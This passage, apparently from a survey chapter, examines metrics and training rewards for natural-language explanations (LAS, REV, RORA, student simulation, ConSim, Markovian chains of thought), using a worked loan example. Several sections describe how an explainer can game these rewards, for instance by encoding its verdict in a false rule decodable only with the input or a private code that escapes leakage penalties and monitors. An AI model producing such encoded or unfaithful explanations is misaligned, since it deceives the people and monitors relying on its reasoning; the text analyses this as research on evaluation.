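The classifier did not receive the photograph as input, so mentioning a red belly earned the same reward whether or not the bird had one. When Hendricks and colleagues gave the explainer a photograph of a cliff swallow with the label "painted bunting", a brightly colored species, it described a red belly and a blue head. Only the training on human descriptions discouraged the explainer from describing features that the bird lacked. A follow-up, *Grounding Visual Explanations* (2018), added a separate model that checks whether each feature named in the sentence appears in the image.

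Hendricks and colleagues wanted sentences that justify a label from visible evidence, and did not aim at faithfulness. They distinguished such justifications from accounts of how the network had reached the label.

### Scoring explanations in two groups

Researchers at the time mostly graded written explanations by how closely their wording matched human-written ones. Hase and colleagues pointed out that this fails when the model makes a mistake. If the right answer is A and the model picks B, an explanation that argues for A resembles the human text but misrepresents the model's decision.

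Their alternative is the leakage-adjusted simulatability score, or LAS. The simulator is T5-Base, a language model with 220 million parameters, trained to predict the explained model's answers. During training they randomly hid either the input or the explanation, so that the same simulator could later make predictions from both, from the input alone and from the explanation alone. Each example then has a gain:

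gain = 1[ŷ|x,e] − 1[ŷ|x]

Here 1[·] equals 1 if the simulator picks the model's answer when given the material after the bar, and 0 if it doesn't. The gain is 1 when the explanation changes the simulator's prediction from wrong to right, −1 when it changes it from right to wrong, and 0 otherwise. All five loan explanations would have a gain of 0, because the simulator already favored "deny" without them.

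Next, they put an explanation in the leaking group if the simulator can pick the answer from it alone, and in the non-leaking group if it can't. The score is the plain average of the two groups' mean gains:

LAS = ½ (mean gain of leaking explanations + mean gain of non-leaking explanations)

Suppose that 900 of 1,000 explanations leak and raise accuracy by 20 points, while the other 100 raise it by 2. The overall gain is 18.2 points, nearly all of it from leakage, while LAS is 11, the average of the two groups' gains. The adjustment limits how much the number of leaking explanations matters, but when an explainer states its verdict, half of the gain from leaking still counts toward the score.

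The leakage test is also rough. With three possible answers, a simulator that learns nothing from an explanation will still guess right about a third of the time, and each lucky guess counts as a leak. The test also counts good reasons such as B as leaks. *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales* (Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith, 2020) discusses a question about what people are trying to do when they eat a hamburger with friends. The options are "have fun", "tasty" and "indigestion", and a person's explanation was "Usually a hamburger with friends indicates a good time". Anyone who sees the options can infer the answer from this explanation without the question, but it is still a sensible reason.

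Most human explanations leak the answer. Wiegreffe and colleagues trained their own model to recover the correct answer from human explanations alone, and it succeeded for 84.84% of them in CoS-E and 97.67% in e-SNLI, almost the same as Hase and colleagues' estimates of leakage. In e-SNLI, the phrasing alone reveals a lot about the answer. For example, "A girl is not a boy" suggests a contradiction even to a reader who knows nothing about the two sentences being compared.

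Hase and colleagues scored human explanations and those of four systems built on T5. The human explanations scored 14.73 points on the commonsense questions and 4.31 on the inference task. The best system scored 10.32 and 6.74. It wrote an argument for each possible answer, and a second model read the arguments and chose an answer. The worst system, a single model that wrote its explanation without being told its own answer, scored −7.07 and −15.83. Its non-leaking explanations tended to mislead the simulator, presumably because they often supported an answer the model had not given.

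### Subtracting what the explanation gives away

LAS is made of right-or-wrong counts and can't serve directly as a training signal. Hase and colleagues therefore trained with a smoother substitute:

reward = α·p(ŷ|x,e) − (1−α)·p(ŷ|e)

The first term of the objective is the usual reconstruction reward for a simulator given both the input and the explanation. The second is a penalty that increases with the simulator's confidence when it is given only the explanation. The weight α, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between the two terms.

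In the loan example, suppose the simulator, without the file, gives "deny" a probability of 0.50 after reading C or D, while its confidence after reading A, B or E is unchanged. The table shows the reward at an even balance and at two higher values of α.

| Explanation | With file | Without file | α = 0.5 | α = 0.8 | α = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. "The application is denied" | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.00 | 0.594 | 0.792 |
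| B. "Debt is 62% of income, above the 45% limit" | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.00 | 0.540 | 0.720 |
| C. "The file was reviewed with care" | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.380 | 0.490 |
| D. "The rule compares debt with 45% of income" | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.620 | 0.760 |
| E. "Applications from district 9 are denied" (false) | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.00 | 0.570 | 0.760 |

At α = 0.5, neither the bare verdict nor the false reason gets any reward. But B, the explanation most applicants would want, also drops to zero and now scores below the empty sentence C. When an explanation leaks so completely that the file adds nothing, the two probabilities are the same number p and the reward is (2α − 1)p. At α = 0.5 this is zero for any p, so a reason that implies the verdict gets the same reward as the verdict itself.

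Raising α restores credit for B, but more for A. Above about 0.845, the bare verdict ranks first again. Hase and colleagues tuned α to get the best LAS and chose 0.8 in three of their four settings and 0.9 in the other. With the invented probabilities in the table, the verdict would rank first at 0.9 but not at 0.8.

False reasons can also escape the penalty. Suppose the explainer writes "Odd-numbered districts are denied". Without the file, the simulator has no way to determine whether the rule applies, so its probability stays at 0.50. With the file, which lists district 9, it predicts a denial. If it gives this sentence as much weight as E, the reward at α = 0.5 is 0.225, which is more than the reward for the true rule D. The explainer could write a sentence like this for any applicant, choosing "odd" or "even" to produce the right verdict. The sentence would then encode the verdict in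 a form that can be decoded only with the file, so a penalty on what the explanation reveals by itself can't detect it.

The mathematics of the first section shows what the penalty favors in general. Take the version of the reward that uses logarithms of both probabilities, and a simulator whose probabilities are exactly right. The expected reward is then

(1−α)·H(ŷ|e) − α·H(ŷ|x,e)

For a perfect simulator, the expected penalized reward at α = 0.5 is half of I(ŷ;x|e), the information that the input still provides about the decision after someone has read the explanation. This information equals H(ŷ|e) − H(ŷ|x,e). If the decision follows from the input by a fixed rule, H(ŷ|x,e) is zero, so the reward is highest when the explanation gives no information about the decision. The penalized reward can favor informative explanations only while the simulator has trouble predicting the decision from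 the input.

### Two ways to train on the reward

Hase and colleagues used a single T5 model as the explainer, which both answered the question and wrote the explanation, and they trained the simulator alongside it. They tried two versions of the explainer, one that wrote its explanation after seeing its own answer and one that wrote from the input alone.

They also tried two ways around the problem that a choice between discrete words has no gradient. In the first, the explainer still writes the most likely word at each step, but training approximates the gradient by treating that choice as a smooth mixture of all the words. This method uses the logarithmic form of the reward. The second method, REINFORCE, uses the probabilities themselves, as in the table.

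With both methods, the explainer also kept learning to answer correctly and to imitate human explanations. The gradient method put half the weight on the simulator's reward and 15% on imitation. The reinforcement method put 95% on the reward and 2.5% on imitation, so it did much less to keep the explanations close to ordinary English.

The training simulator was T5-Small, which has 60 million parameters. Hase and colleagues then trained a T5-Base simulator to calculate the final scores. As with word selection, scoring with a new simulator doesn't rule out a private code.

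### What the training changed

The table shows LAS, in percentage points, before and after this training.

| Task and explainer | Before | Gradient method | Reinforcement method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commonsense, sees its answer | −1.31 | 3.08 | −9.15 |
| Commonsense, input only | −7.07 | −6.32 | −5.04 |
| Inference, sees its answer | 4.34 | 3.03 | −0.61 |
| Inference, input only | −15.83 | −10.08 | −10.80 |

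The clearest success was a reduction in leakage. For the commonsense explainer that sees its answer, the gradient method cut the share of leaking explanations from 85.58% to 75.21%. Its LAS rose by 4.39 points, but this was within the margin of error. Only one of the four LAS changes under the gradient method was statistically significant, the rise from −15.83 to −10.08 on the inference task. That score is still well below zero, so by this measure the explanations did more harm than good.

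That one result is also less secure than its significance suggests, because neural networks can end up quite different when training starts from different random numbers. Hase and colleagues retrained the original systems from two more starting points, and the explainer that had scored −15.83 now scored −5.55 and −4.66, both better than the −10.08 of the version trained with the reward. They could train against the simulator from only one starting point. The significance test accounts for the choice of test examples but not for variation between training runs, so the improvement may come from an unusually bad baseline.

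Hase and colleagues describe the reinforcement training as unstable and advise caution about its results. One result fits the calculation above. On the inference task, before reinforcement training, the simulator predicted 99.97% of the answers of the explainer that sees its answer. Afterward, it predicted 93.05%, and LAS was close to zero with a narrow margin of error. An explainer that had learned to write sentences that had little to do with its answers would produce this pattern, since such sentences avoid the penalty and the simulator can predict most answers from the input alone. The explanations also became much less similar to human ones.

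The game did not significantly change how often the explainers answered correctly. The largest change was a drop of 3.37 points on the commonsense questions.

### Checking the simulator against people

All these scores depend on T5 as a stand-in for a human reader. To check how well T5 matches people, three members of the team acted as the simulator on 600 examples, with explanations from people and from the best system. Their judgments of leakage had a rank correlation of 0.53 with T5's, and the correlation was 0.29 for the gain on individual examples.

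Most of the disagreements over leakage were cases that T5 had missed. The human simulators could pick the answer from 87 of the 214 explanations that T5 had put in the non-leaking group. LAS gives this group half the weight no matter how small it is, so these errors can affect the score considerably.

The disagreements over gain came from the difference between the two readers. The explanations had helped T5 in 159 cases. Of these 159 explanations, 50 also corrected a human prediction, 5 made a correct one wrong, and 104 made no difference, often because the person could already predict the answer from the question. In one example, John finds his old water hose near his car, and the system explains its answer with "garage is the only place where you can find old water hoses". This untrue sentence helped T5, but the human simulator didn't need it.

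People were better at predicting human answers and models were better at predicting model answers, with an average difference of 12.83 points. Hase and colleagues warn that training an explainer and a simulator together may widen this gap. The simulator may then do better with explanations that help people less.

In a second check, crowd workers rated from 1 to 5 how well explanations supported the chosen answer. The ratings did not follow LAS. The best predictor was leakage, meaning whether T5 could recover the answer from the explanation alone, although the effect was small. On the inference task, explanations that leaked averaged 3.21 and the others 3.02. The instructions told workers to give low ratings to explanations that only repeated the answer, so their preference for leaking explanations suggests that many of these contained reasons like B, which the training penalty makes less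 likely.

The score also depended on the simulator. When Hase and colleagues used RoBERTa-Large instead of T5 as the simulator, the score for human explanations on the inference task fell from 4.31 to −1.09. The lower score was within the margin of error of zero, so it is unclear whether the explanations helped RoBERTa-Large.

### When nearly every explanation leaks

Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Explanations*, soon identified a weakness in the two-group average. If every explanation leaks, the non-leaking group is empty and LAS is undefined. If all but one leak, that one explanation determines half the score. Suppose 999 of 1,000 explanations leak by stating the verdict, and they raise the simulator's accuracy by 20 points. LAS is then 60 if the last explanation corrects a prediction and −40 if it makes a correct prediction wrong. A score of 60 is about four times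 that of human explanations on the commonsense questions.

This is a real possibility because nearly all human explanations in e-SNLI leak. In the original results, the score of 4.34 on the inference task had a margin of error of 4.12 points, which was already a sign of the problem. Hase and colleagues note that these margins widen when the non-leaking group is very small.

*Logical Satisfiability of Counterfactuals for Faithful Explanations in NLI* (Sia, Belyy and colleagues, 2022) shows a more direct failure of LAS. It uses a version of the inference task in which a picture replaces the first sentence, and compares an explainer trained on the picture, the sentence and the label with one trained on the label alone. The second explainer had no access to the picture or the sentence, so its text could not contain case-specific reasons, yet its LAS was higher, at 0.068 compared with 0.047. *RORA*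 (Jiang, Lu and colleagues, 2024), a later paper on scoring that resists leakage, reports the same kind of reversal on a set of yes-or-no questions, with a LAS of 0.131 for sentences that merely restate the question with its answer and 0.024 for human explanations.

Pruthi and colleagues proposed withholding explanations from the simulator during testing, as the later *ConSim* protocol also does. Their simulator is a student model trained on a teacher model's decisions and explanations. To check that revealing the verdict doesn't help, they highlighted the first tenth of the words in a movie review if the verdict was positive and the next tenth if it was negative. These highlights would earn a perfect score in Treviso and Martins's game. A student trained on 1,000 reviews with the highlights agreed with the teacher on 82.8% of new reviews, compared with 91.5% for a student trained without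 explanations.

The drawback is that the score now depends on how well the student learns from explanations, which is different from whether a reader can use them. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* compared the two approaches on language models in 2026. Explanations that filled a fixed template with the most important words helped a model that read them, but the gains did not carry over to a student trained on them.

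Hase did not regard the 2020 method as a solution. In a 2021 review of the field, Hase and Shen wrote that it was "not fully clear" how to train models to reveal their reasoning truthfully in natural language, even for a single kind of task.

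## Measuring what an explanation adds once it gives away the verdict

Penalizing leakage lowers the scores of good reasons as well as bare verdicts, because a simulator can recover the decision from either. Several research groups have instead tried to measure what an explanation adds beyond the verdict. Such a measure might also work as a training reward if explanations could not score well just by restating the verdict.

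### Comparing an explanation with an empty sentence

In *REV*, Chen, Brahman and colleagues (2022) credit an explanation only for what it adds to a "vacuous rationale", their term for a sentence that contains the answer but no reason for it. For the question "Where can personal mushrooms be kept fresh?" and the answer "refrigerator", the vacuous rationale is "Personal mushrooms can be kept fresh in the refrigerator".

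They measure the addition as usable information in the sense of Xu and colleagues, which depends on a chosen family V of models. Here the family consists of all the models that training can produce from T5-Large, a larger version of the language model that Hase and colleagues used. With b for the vacuous sentence, y for the answer and e for the explanation, the quantity is

I_V(e→y|b) = H_V(y|b) − H_V(y|e,b)

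The first term is the lowest average loss that any model in the family can reach when it predicts the answer from the vacuous sentence. The second is the lowest loss when it also has the explanation. Chen and colleagues approximate the two by training one model, g′, on vacuous sentences and another, g, on vacuous sentences combined with human explanations. The score of a single explanation is

REV = log g(y|e,b) − log g′(y|b)

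Suppose g′ gives "refrigerator" a probability of 0.40, and g gives it 0.80 after reading that cold slows decay. The score is log 2, or 0.69. An explanation that only repeats the vacuous sentence leaves the probability near 0.40 and scores about zero, and one that supports the pantry scores below zero. The starting probability can be as low as 0.40, even though the sentence contains the answer, because the model doesn't see the question separately and has to work out which words in the sentence are the answer.

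On ECQA, a set of commonsense questions with fairly careful human explanations, vacuous sentences scored low on REV but high on LAS and on a similar measure by Wiegreffe and colleagues. Chen and colleagues asked crowd workers to judge explanations for 230 of the questions. The workers ranked people's explanations first, followed by those of three T5 systems. REV produced the same order, while the two older measures swapped the last two systems. REV was also more informative on 250 explanations written by GPT-3, an early large language model. The older measures count only right and wrong predictions, and they gave more than half of these explanations a score of zero.

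REV does not check whether an explanation is true. A false claim that refrigerators give off a preserving gas could raise the probability as much as the true one about cold. REV also gives high scores to good arguments for wrong answers. The language models GPT-3 and LaMDA answered 77% and 59% of a set of commonsense questions correctly, but their explanations had similar average scores, 0.92 and 0.99. Chen and colleagues list this as a limitation. It matters less when the aim is to explain what a model decided, since a mistaken loan refusal needs an explanation too.

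A more basic weakness is that the comparison depends on how well a model can predict the answer from the vacuous sentence. Jiang and colleagues point out that if it can do so perfectly, H_V(y|b) is close to zero and no explanation can add anything. For example, a model given "This loan application is denied" might assign "deny" a probability of 0.98, so the best possible explanation would score only −log 0.98, or 0.02. This may have happened on e-SNLI, where the vacuous sentences were paraphrases of statements such as "A implies B". Human explanations scored only 0.08 on e-SNLI, compared with 0.79 on ECQA. Chen and colleagues attribute the low score to explanations that follow a fixed template for each label, but the choice of baseline could produce the same result.

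On yes-or-no questions, REV failed in the opposite direction. When Jiang and colleagues tested it, sentences such as "The answer is True" scored 0.147, while human explanations scored −0.038. The vacuous sentences REV used as a baseline restated the question as a fact without the word "True" or "False", so the verdict presumably still counted as new information.

### Training the evaluator to ignore the leak

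Jiang and colleagues propose RORA, a method that identifies the words that leak the verdict. One of their questions is whether Chuck Norris could ride a horse. The human-written explanation is that Norris is a person, horses are bigger than people, and people can ride horses. Adding "The answer is True" leaks the verdict, and a good metric should give the same score with or without that sentence.

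RORA first trains a small, simple classifier to predict the answer from the explanation alone. It then calculates how much each word contributes to the classifier's predictions, averaged over the dataset, and marks the words above a threshold. Jiang and colleagues chose a weak classifier because it is too simple to model an argument, so whatever it relies on is probably a shortcut, such as the word "True".

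Next, a language model fills in the marked words again, once for each possible answer. One copy of the dataset might now contain "The answer is True" and another "The answer is False", but the label stays the same in both. The final step trains an evaluator on all the copies with the objective

Σ over copies of (prediction loss + λ · penalty)

The penalty is the squared gradient of the loss with respect to a factor that scales the evaluator's output. It is zero if making the evaluator uniformly more or less confident would not improve its predictions on that copy. An evaluator that trusts the word "True" would do well on one copy and badly on the other, so it would want different confidence levels for the two and incur a penalty. The score compares the evaluator p with a model p₀ that never sees an explanation:

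RORA = log p(y|x,e) − log p₀(y|x)

If p₀ gives "True" a probability of 0.50 and the three facts about people and horses raise it to 0.60, the score is 0.18. It should stay at 0.18 when the explanation also states the answer. The table shows results on StrategyQA, the set of yes-or-no questions this example comes from. The middle column uses the same formula with an ordinary evaluator, trained without the steps that remove leaks.

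| Explanation | RORA | Ordinary evaluator | REV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written facts | 0.115 | 0.121 | −0.038 |
| The same facts plus the answer | 0.119 | 0.673 | 0.145 |
| The question restated as a fact | 0.043 | 0.505 | −0.005 |
| Only the answer | 0.038 | 0.673 | 0.147 |

With the ordinary evaluator, stating the answer scores 0.673, when the total uncertainty in an evenly balanced yes-or-no question is 0.693 (log 2). RORA removes almost all of this advantage and leaves the credit for the facts roughly unchanged. It also ranked explanations from four language models in the same order as human raters did, while REV gave its lowest scores to the two models people rated highest. For individual explanations, RORA's scores had a modest correlation of 0.36 with the human ratings, compared with only 0.05 for REV.

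The results depend on the weight λ. As λ rose from 1 to 20, the scores with and without the stated answer converged. Above about 100, the evaluator began to ignore the reasons too, and all the scores fell toward zero.

Whether a good reason keeps its credit also depends on how capable the evaluator is. In the loan example, "above the 45% limit" would appear with every denial and no approval. The weak classifier would probably mark "above", and the rewriting step would put "below" in some copies, so the evaluator would learn to ignore the comparison. It could still reach the verdict from 62% and 45%, but only if it can compare the two numbers itself.

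A false explanation can go undetected. The weak classifier isn't given the loan file, so nothing leads it to mark "odd" in "Odd-numbered districts are denied", although anyone with the file can work out the verdict from that sentence. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that RORA doesn't test whether explanations are factual. If RORA were used as a training reward, its evaluator would need regular retraining as the explainer changed, because it is fitted to a particular set of explanations. The explainer would also be rewarded for any leak that the weak classifier missed.

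### Explaining past cases and testing on new ones

Pruthi and colleagues avoid having to find the leak by taking the explanations away before the test. They compare the student with someone who is hoping to get into graduate school and studies past applications, the committee's decisions and its reasons. The reasons are useful if they help this person predict decisions on future applications, which arrive without reasons. If A is the share of new cases on which the student and the teacher agree, the value of a set of explanations is

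value = A(student trained with explanations) − A(student trained without them)

Now suppose a student model has to learn the bank's rule from twenty past files. "The application is denied" adds nothing, because the student already has the verdict for each file. "The rule compares debt with 45% of income" tells it what to look for. "Applications from district 9 are denied" makes its predictions worse for low-debt applicants from that district. Testing the student on new cases can therefore catch a false rule that REV and RORA would miss, but only if the new cases expose the error. If nearly everyone in district 9 has heavy debts, the false rule will help the student too.

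In experiments by Pruthi and colleagues, the explanations were highlighted words. The student models learned either to give these words more attention or to predict which words the teacher had highlighted. For a student trained on 600 movie reviews, human highlights raised agreement with human labels from 75.5% to 81.5%. With 1,200 reviews the gain was 2.9 points, since a student with more examples needs less explanation. The more human highlights the researchers removed at random, the worse the students did.

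The best automatic highlights were the words to which the teacher gave the most attention. They raised agreement from 91.5% to 93.9% for a student trained on 1,000 reviews. Highlights that encoded the verdict by position lowered agreement, except for a weaker student trained on 4,000 reviews, where they raised it from 71.1% without highlights to 77.4%. Random highlights raised it to 75.8%, so most of the gain probably came from the additional learning task rather than the encoded verdict.

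Pruthi and colleagues point out a loophole in the measure. An explanation could consist of all the teacher's weights, and a student that copied them would always agree with the teacher. They close this loophole by allowing only forms of explanation that people can understand, and by using students whose architecture differs from the teacher's.

It is harder to tell whether the results carry over to people. Pruthi and colleagues had 30 crowd workers study 40 explained movie reviews each and predict the teacher's verdict on 20 more, with equal numbers of right and wrong verdicts. Workers who had seen random highlights averaged 75%, compared with 69% for attention and 68% for LIME, another highlighting method. The differences were not statistically significant, so the study gives no evidence that the highlights that taught the models best also taught people.

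*Learning to Scaffold* (2022) turns this measure into a training objective, optimizing explanations for how well they teach a student. This is harder than using a reconstruction reward because the student's later accuracy depends on everything it studied, so a trainer can't directly tell from it how much a single explanation contributed.

### Simulators that solve the task themselves

A language model can replace the trained student if its prompt includes the explained examples, as in the *ConSim* protocol (Poché and colleagues, 2025). But unlike a student trained from a few hundred cases, a language model may already know how to do the task. When the prompt contained the real class names, explanations made no clear difference to how well GPT-4o-mini predicted a classifier's decisions. Poché and colleagues concluded that the model was taking a shortcut and ignoring the explanations.

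Poché and colleagues replicated and extended the study in 2026. They used six text datasets, including biographies labeled by profession, film reviews, news and emotions, with one classifier per dataset. The explanations they tested described concepts found in the classifier's internal activity, listed the words that mattered most, or gave a written rationale. The four simulators were Qwen-3.5-9B, Gemma-4-12B, Phi-4 and Llama-3.1-8B, all small enough to run on a single machine.

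In each run, the simulator studied 20 texts and predicted the classifier's answers on 20 others. Poché and colleagues repeated the runs with 50 random seeds. The classifier was wrong on half of the texts. Otherwise, a simulator could predict an accurate classifier's answers just by classifying the texts well. Even so, simulators given only the task and the class names scored above 0.7 on several datasets, presumably because texts that mislead one model often mislead another.

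Explanations made little difference. For Qwen, Gemma and Phi, concept explanations generally added one to three points, and written rationales didn't reliably help. For Llama, every kind of explanation lowered the average score. Under any two kinds of prompt, with or without explanations, a simulator made the same prediction in 77% to 90% of cases.

The IMDB film reviews show the shortcut most clearly. Given only the class names, every simulator labeled more than 90% of the reviews correctly, but across all prompts the simulators agreed with the classifier between 45% and 53% of the time. They were judging the reviews instead of predicting the classifier's decisions. Telling them to reproduce another model's decisions, even when they disagreed, generally made their scores worse.

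The quality of the explanations also made little difference. Two methods both scored 0.712 on a group of medical professions. For dentists, one described its main concept with words such as "Scholarship" and "Professor" and counted it as evidence against the class. The other used "D.D.S.", "Dentistry" and "teeth" as evidence for it.

Even when explanations help, the simulator may be learning about the task rather than the model. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* tested this by giving a simulator one model's chain of thought and asking it to predict another model's answers. When the simulator saw Llama-3-8B's reasoning, its rate of exactly predicting Llama's own answers rose by 24.0 percentage points. Its rate for two other models rose by 18.2 points on average, so most of the benefit probably came from information about the passages and questions that any of the models could have supplied.

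Hiding the class names behind labels such as "Class_0" stops the simulator from solving the task directly, but it also lets a dummy explanation that only names the predicted class rank first. With Qwen as the simulator, this dummy explanation beat prompts without explanations by 0.138 and the best real method by 0.022. With the real class names visible, it differed from no explanation by only 0.002.

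These figures imply that the best real method improved on no explanation by about 0.116, less than a simple key to the labels did. Some of that improvement may also have come from revealing what the labels mean, since "D.D.S., Dentistry, teeth" identifies Class_0 almost as well as "dentist" does. Removing the class names from the explanations would not fix this, because synonyms would still reveal the classes.

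Poché and colleagues recommend using a test set with a higher proportion of the classifier's mistakes than would occur naturally, and including a baseline that only leaks the label. Researchers should also try several simulators, prefer the stronger ones and report the results for each. They should repeat the runs often enough for stable estimates and report effect sizes as well as significance. The tasks should be new or difficult enough that the simulator can't rely on what it already knows. The leakage baseline would also be an easy way to check a training reward. If a sentence that only names the class scores higher than every real explanation, training on that score would reward the explainer for writing such sentences.

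The simulators in this study had at most about 15 billion parameters and didn't reason before answering. A stronger model might make better use of explanations, but it would also be better at solving the task without them.

### Court decisions that reveal the result

Leakage also occurs when people explain their own decisions. A judge usually writes the account of the facts after reaching a decision, and may select and phrase the facts to support it. Watson, Ribeiro de Faria and colleagues (2026), in *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction*, studied how this affects models that predict the outcomes of claims in the UK Employment Tribunal, which hears disputes such as unfair dismissal and unpaid wages.

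The data covered 33,158 claims from 13,253 decisions. For each claim, the models received a short description and a summary of the facts, both extracted from the decision by a language model. The language model was told to leave the outcome out of the summaries. Even so, at least one of two legal annotators found that the text revealed the outcome for 289 of the 1,128 test claims, or 25.6%. All but one of the standard classifiers predicted the outcomes of these claims more accurately than those of the other test claims. The exception considered words only one at a time, so it couldn't recognize phrases such as "judgment for claimant".

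One of Watson and colleagues' best classifiers used 5,000 three-word phrases. They then had a language model search these phrases for signs of the outcome, and it flagged 200, including "claimant failed to". The table shows how well the classifier predicted wins, losses and other outcomes with and without the flagged phrases. The score is F1 averaged over the three outcomes, as a percentage.

| Phrases available to the classifier | Score |
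|---|---|
| All phrases | 62.3 |
| Only the 200 flagged phrases | 56.1 |
| All in training, flagged ones removed for the test | 60.9 |
| Flagged ones removed before training | 61.6 |

Two legal experts who predicted the outcomes from the same summaries scored about 51, lower than the classifier that had only the 200 flagged phrases. But removing those phrases barely lowered the classifier's score. Watson and colleagues take this as evidence that the texts contain useful information besides the leaks. The leak may also be broader than any list of phrases. If a judge mentions mainly the facts that favor the winner, the choice of facts reveals the result even when each sentence is neutral, just as a selector can reveal its verdict on a mixed beer review by passing on only the complaints.

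### When a reason implies its conclusion

Some of the flagged phrases may not be leakage. "Claimant failed to" could come from a statement that the claimant failed to prove the case, which reports the result, or that the claimant failed to file on time, which both sides may have known before the hearing and which can decide a claim. "Unauthorised deduction from", another flagged phrase, predicted wins, but it could just describe the allegation in a claim about unpaid wages.

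The same ambiguity affects any complete explanation. Suppose the bank writes, "Debt is 62% of income, and we deny every application above 45%". A competent reader will be certain of the verdict with or without the file, just as they would be after reading "The application is denied". Both q(ŷ|e) and q(ŷ|x,e) are close to 1 for both explanations, and q(ŷ|x) doesn't depend on the explanation. Any score calculated only from these three probabilities must therefore be about the same for the reason as for the bare verdict.

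To distinguish a leaked verdict from a reason, a score needs more than how well the explanation predicts this decision. REV adds a sentence that stands in for the verdict, the student test adds other cases, and RORA adds the assumption that a weak reader can use a leak but not a reason. That assumption works against clear writing, because the more plainly someone states a reason, the weaker a reader can be and still draw the conclusion from it.

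Even experts have trouble deciding which phrases leak the verdict. When Watson and colleagues had a law professor and a doctoral candidate in law independently classify 30 of the tribunal phrases as leaks or not, the two agreed on 73% of them. The language model that had produced the list of 200 agreed with the candidate on 67% and with the professor on 53%. The reviewers saw the phrases without the surrounding sentences, so they could not check what a claimant had "failed to" do, though a classifier can learn to predict a loss from those words without that information.

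## Rewarding reasoning from which a known answer can be recovered

Language models usually write a chain of thought before they answer a hard question, and a reconstruction reward can treat that text as the explanation. Two methods from 2024 and 2025 reward the chain of thought when a reader can recover the correct answer from it. The reward is therefore based on log q(y\*|e), where y\* is the answer in the dataset, instead of log q(ŷ|e).

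The two rewards are the same when the model's decision is correct, but they favor opposite explanations when it is wrong. Suppose the bank's model misreads a file and denies a loan to an applicant whose debt is 30% of income. The explanation "Debt is 80% of income, above the 45% limit" reveals the misreading and lets a simulator predict the denial, so it earns a high reward if the target is the model's decision and a low one if the target is the correct ruling, approval. The explanation "Debt is 30% of income, below the 45% limit" earns a high reward if the target is the correct ruling, even though it contradicts the model's decision.

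Using a known answer as the target has two practical advantages. The model can't raise its reward just by making its own decisions more predictable, as a bank could by denying everyone. Better reasoning also tends to make the model better at the task, because it usually writes its reasoning before answering. But the reward never encourages the model to explain its mistakes, which are often what people most want to understand.

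*Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) keeps the model's own output as the target. Its training signal is the mutual information between the chain of thought and the output, with no reward for correct answers. This is meant to make the reasoning useful again to monitors (models that check it for problems) after other training has made it less informative. By itself, mutual information is highest when the reasoning simply states the output.

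### Hiding the question

In *Markovian Transformers for Informative Language Modeling*, Viteri, Lamparth and colleagues (2024) have a model read a question and write a chain of thought of limited length. They then remove the question, and the same model has to predict the correct answer from the chain alone. They call this Markovian because in a Markov process the next step depends only on the current state, which here is the chain. For GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, the chain is limited to 100 tokens (words or pieces of words).

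The reward is

R = log π(y\*|c) − log π′(y\*|c′)

Here c is the chain the model writes, and π(y\*|c) is the probability it then gives the correct answer. A frozen copy of the original model writes its own chain, c′, and gives the correct answer a probability of π′(y\*|c′). If the two probabilities are 0.80 and 0.10, the reward is log 8, or 2.08.

Like the baseline in the loan example, the comparison with the frozen copy doesn't change which chains training favors, because the algorithm compares all the chains in a batch with the same frozen one. It is still useful for reporting how far the model has improved on its starting point.

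The same network is both explainer and simulator, so training changes both its writing and its predictions, and it could develop a private code. To discourage this, Viteri and colleagues add a penalty of 0.1 times the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's distribution over chains and the frozen copy's. The penalty grows as the chains become less like those the original model would write.

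The table shows the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters. In the last column, the model was trained the same way but could still see the question when it answered.

| Task | Before training | Question hidden | Question visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 19.6% | 57.1% | 63.3% |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 36.1% | 79.9% | 78.6% |
| Sums of fifteen numbers | 1.0% | 98.0% | 97.0% |
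| MMLU (exams in many subjects) | 21.4% | 55.5% | 68.7% |
| SVAMP (short arithmetic problems) | 18.0% | 42.3% | 43.3% |

Hiding the question lowers scores by 3.6 points on average. Most of the drop comes from MMLU and GSM8K, and the differences on the other benchmarks are within the margin of error. Even the GSM8K gap may be due to training details, because a simpler version that didn't directly train the prediction step reached 62.2% with the question hidden.

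Some of the improvement probably comes from learning to use the limited space. On one sampled sum, the untrained model used its 150 tokens to give general advice, such as adding the numbers in groups, and did not add any of them. On a word problem about the weights of two frogs, it set up an equation and stopped.

### What the chain contains

"Add the numbers one at a time" is useless to a reader who doesn't have the question, just as the bank's general rule is useless to someone without the loan file. The chain has to contain either the facts that determine the answer or the answer itself. The trained model's chain for the sample sum contains both, since it adds the fifteen numbers one by one and then states that the answer is 761. The chain about the frogs also ends with the answer, 108 pounds. A reader could answer both questions from those final statements alone.

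Viteri and colleagues argue that the model needs the steps anyway. A network does a fixed amount of computation for each token, so it can't add fifteen numbers while reading them and has to write down the intermediate sums to reach 761. This argument is convincing for long sums but less so for a science question that the model can answer without intermediate steps. There, a chain could state the answer first, then give reasons that played no part in choosing it, and still earn the same reward.

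A length limit prevents copying only when the target is longer than the chain. In another experiment, the model read 200 tokens of a Wikipedia article and wrote a 50-token chain, from which it had to predict the article's next 100 tokens, too many to copy into the chain. In the question sets, the answer is much shorter than the chain, so the limit does not prevent copying.

To test how much the trained models relied on their chains of thought, Viteri and colleagues deleted, replaced or cut off parts of the text. Averaged over all these changes, the model that couldn't see the question lost 25.0 points more accuracy on ARC-Challenge than the one that could. The extra loss was 11.2 points on SVAMP, 5.3 on GSM8K and 4.4 on MMLU. On Wikipedia, the extra loss in log probability rose from 0.235 when they corrupted 20% of the chain to 0.981 when they corrupted all of it.

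Most of this follows from the design, since a model that can see the question can still work from it when the chain is damaged. The sums are an exception. When 20% of the characters were wrong, both models lost about half of their correct answers. Seeing the question didn't help, presumably because neither model could add fifteen numbers without written steps, so both had to rely on the chain.

The tests also don't show whether a model relies on the reasons in its chain or on a stated answer. On ARC-Challenge, the model without the question lost 43.9 points more than the other model when text was cut from the start of the chain, but only 6.9 points more when it was cut from the end. This may be because that model tended to state its answer early.

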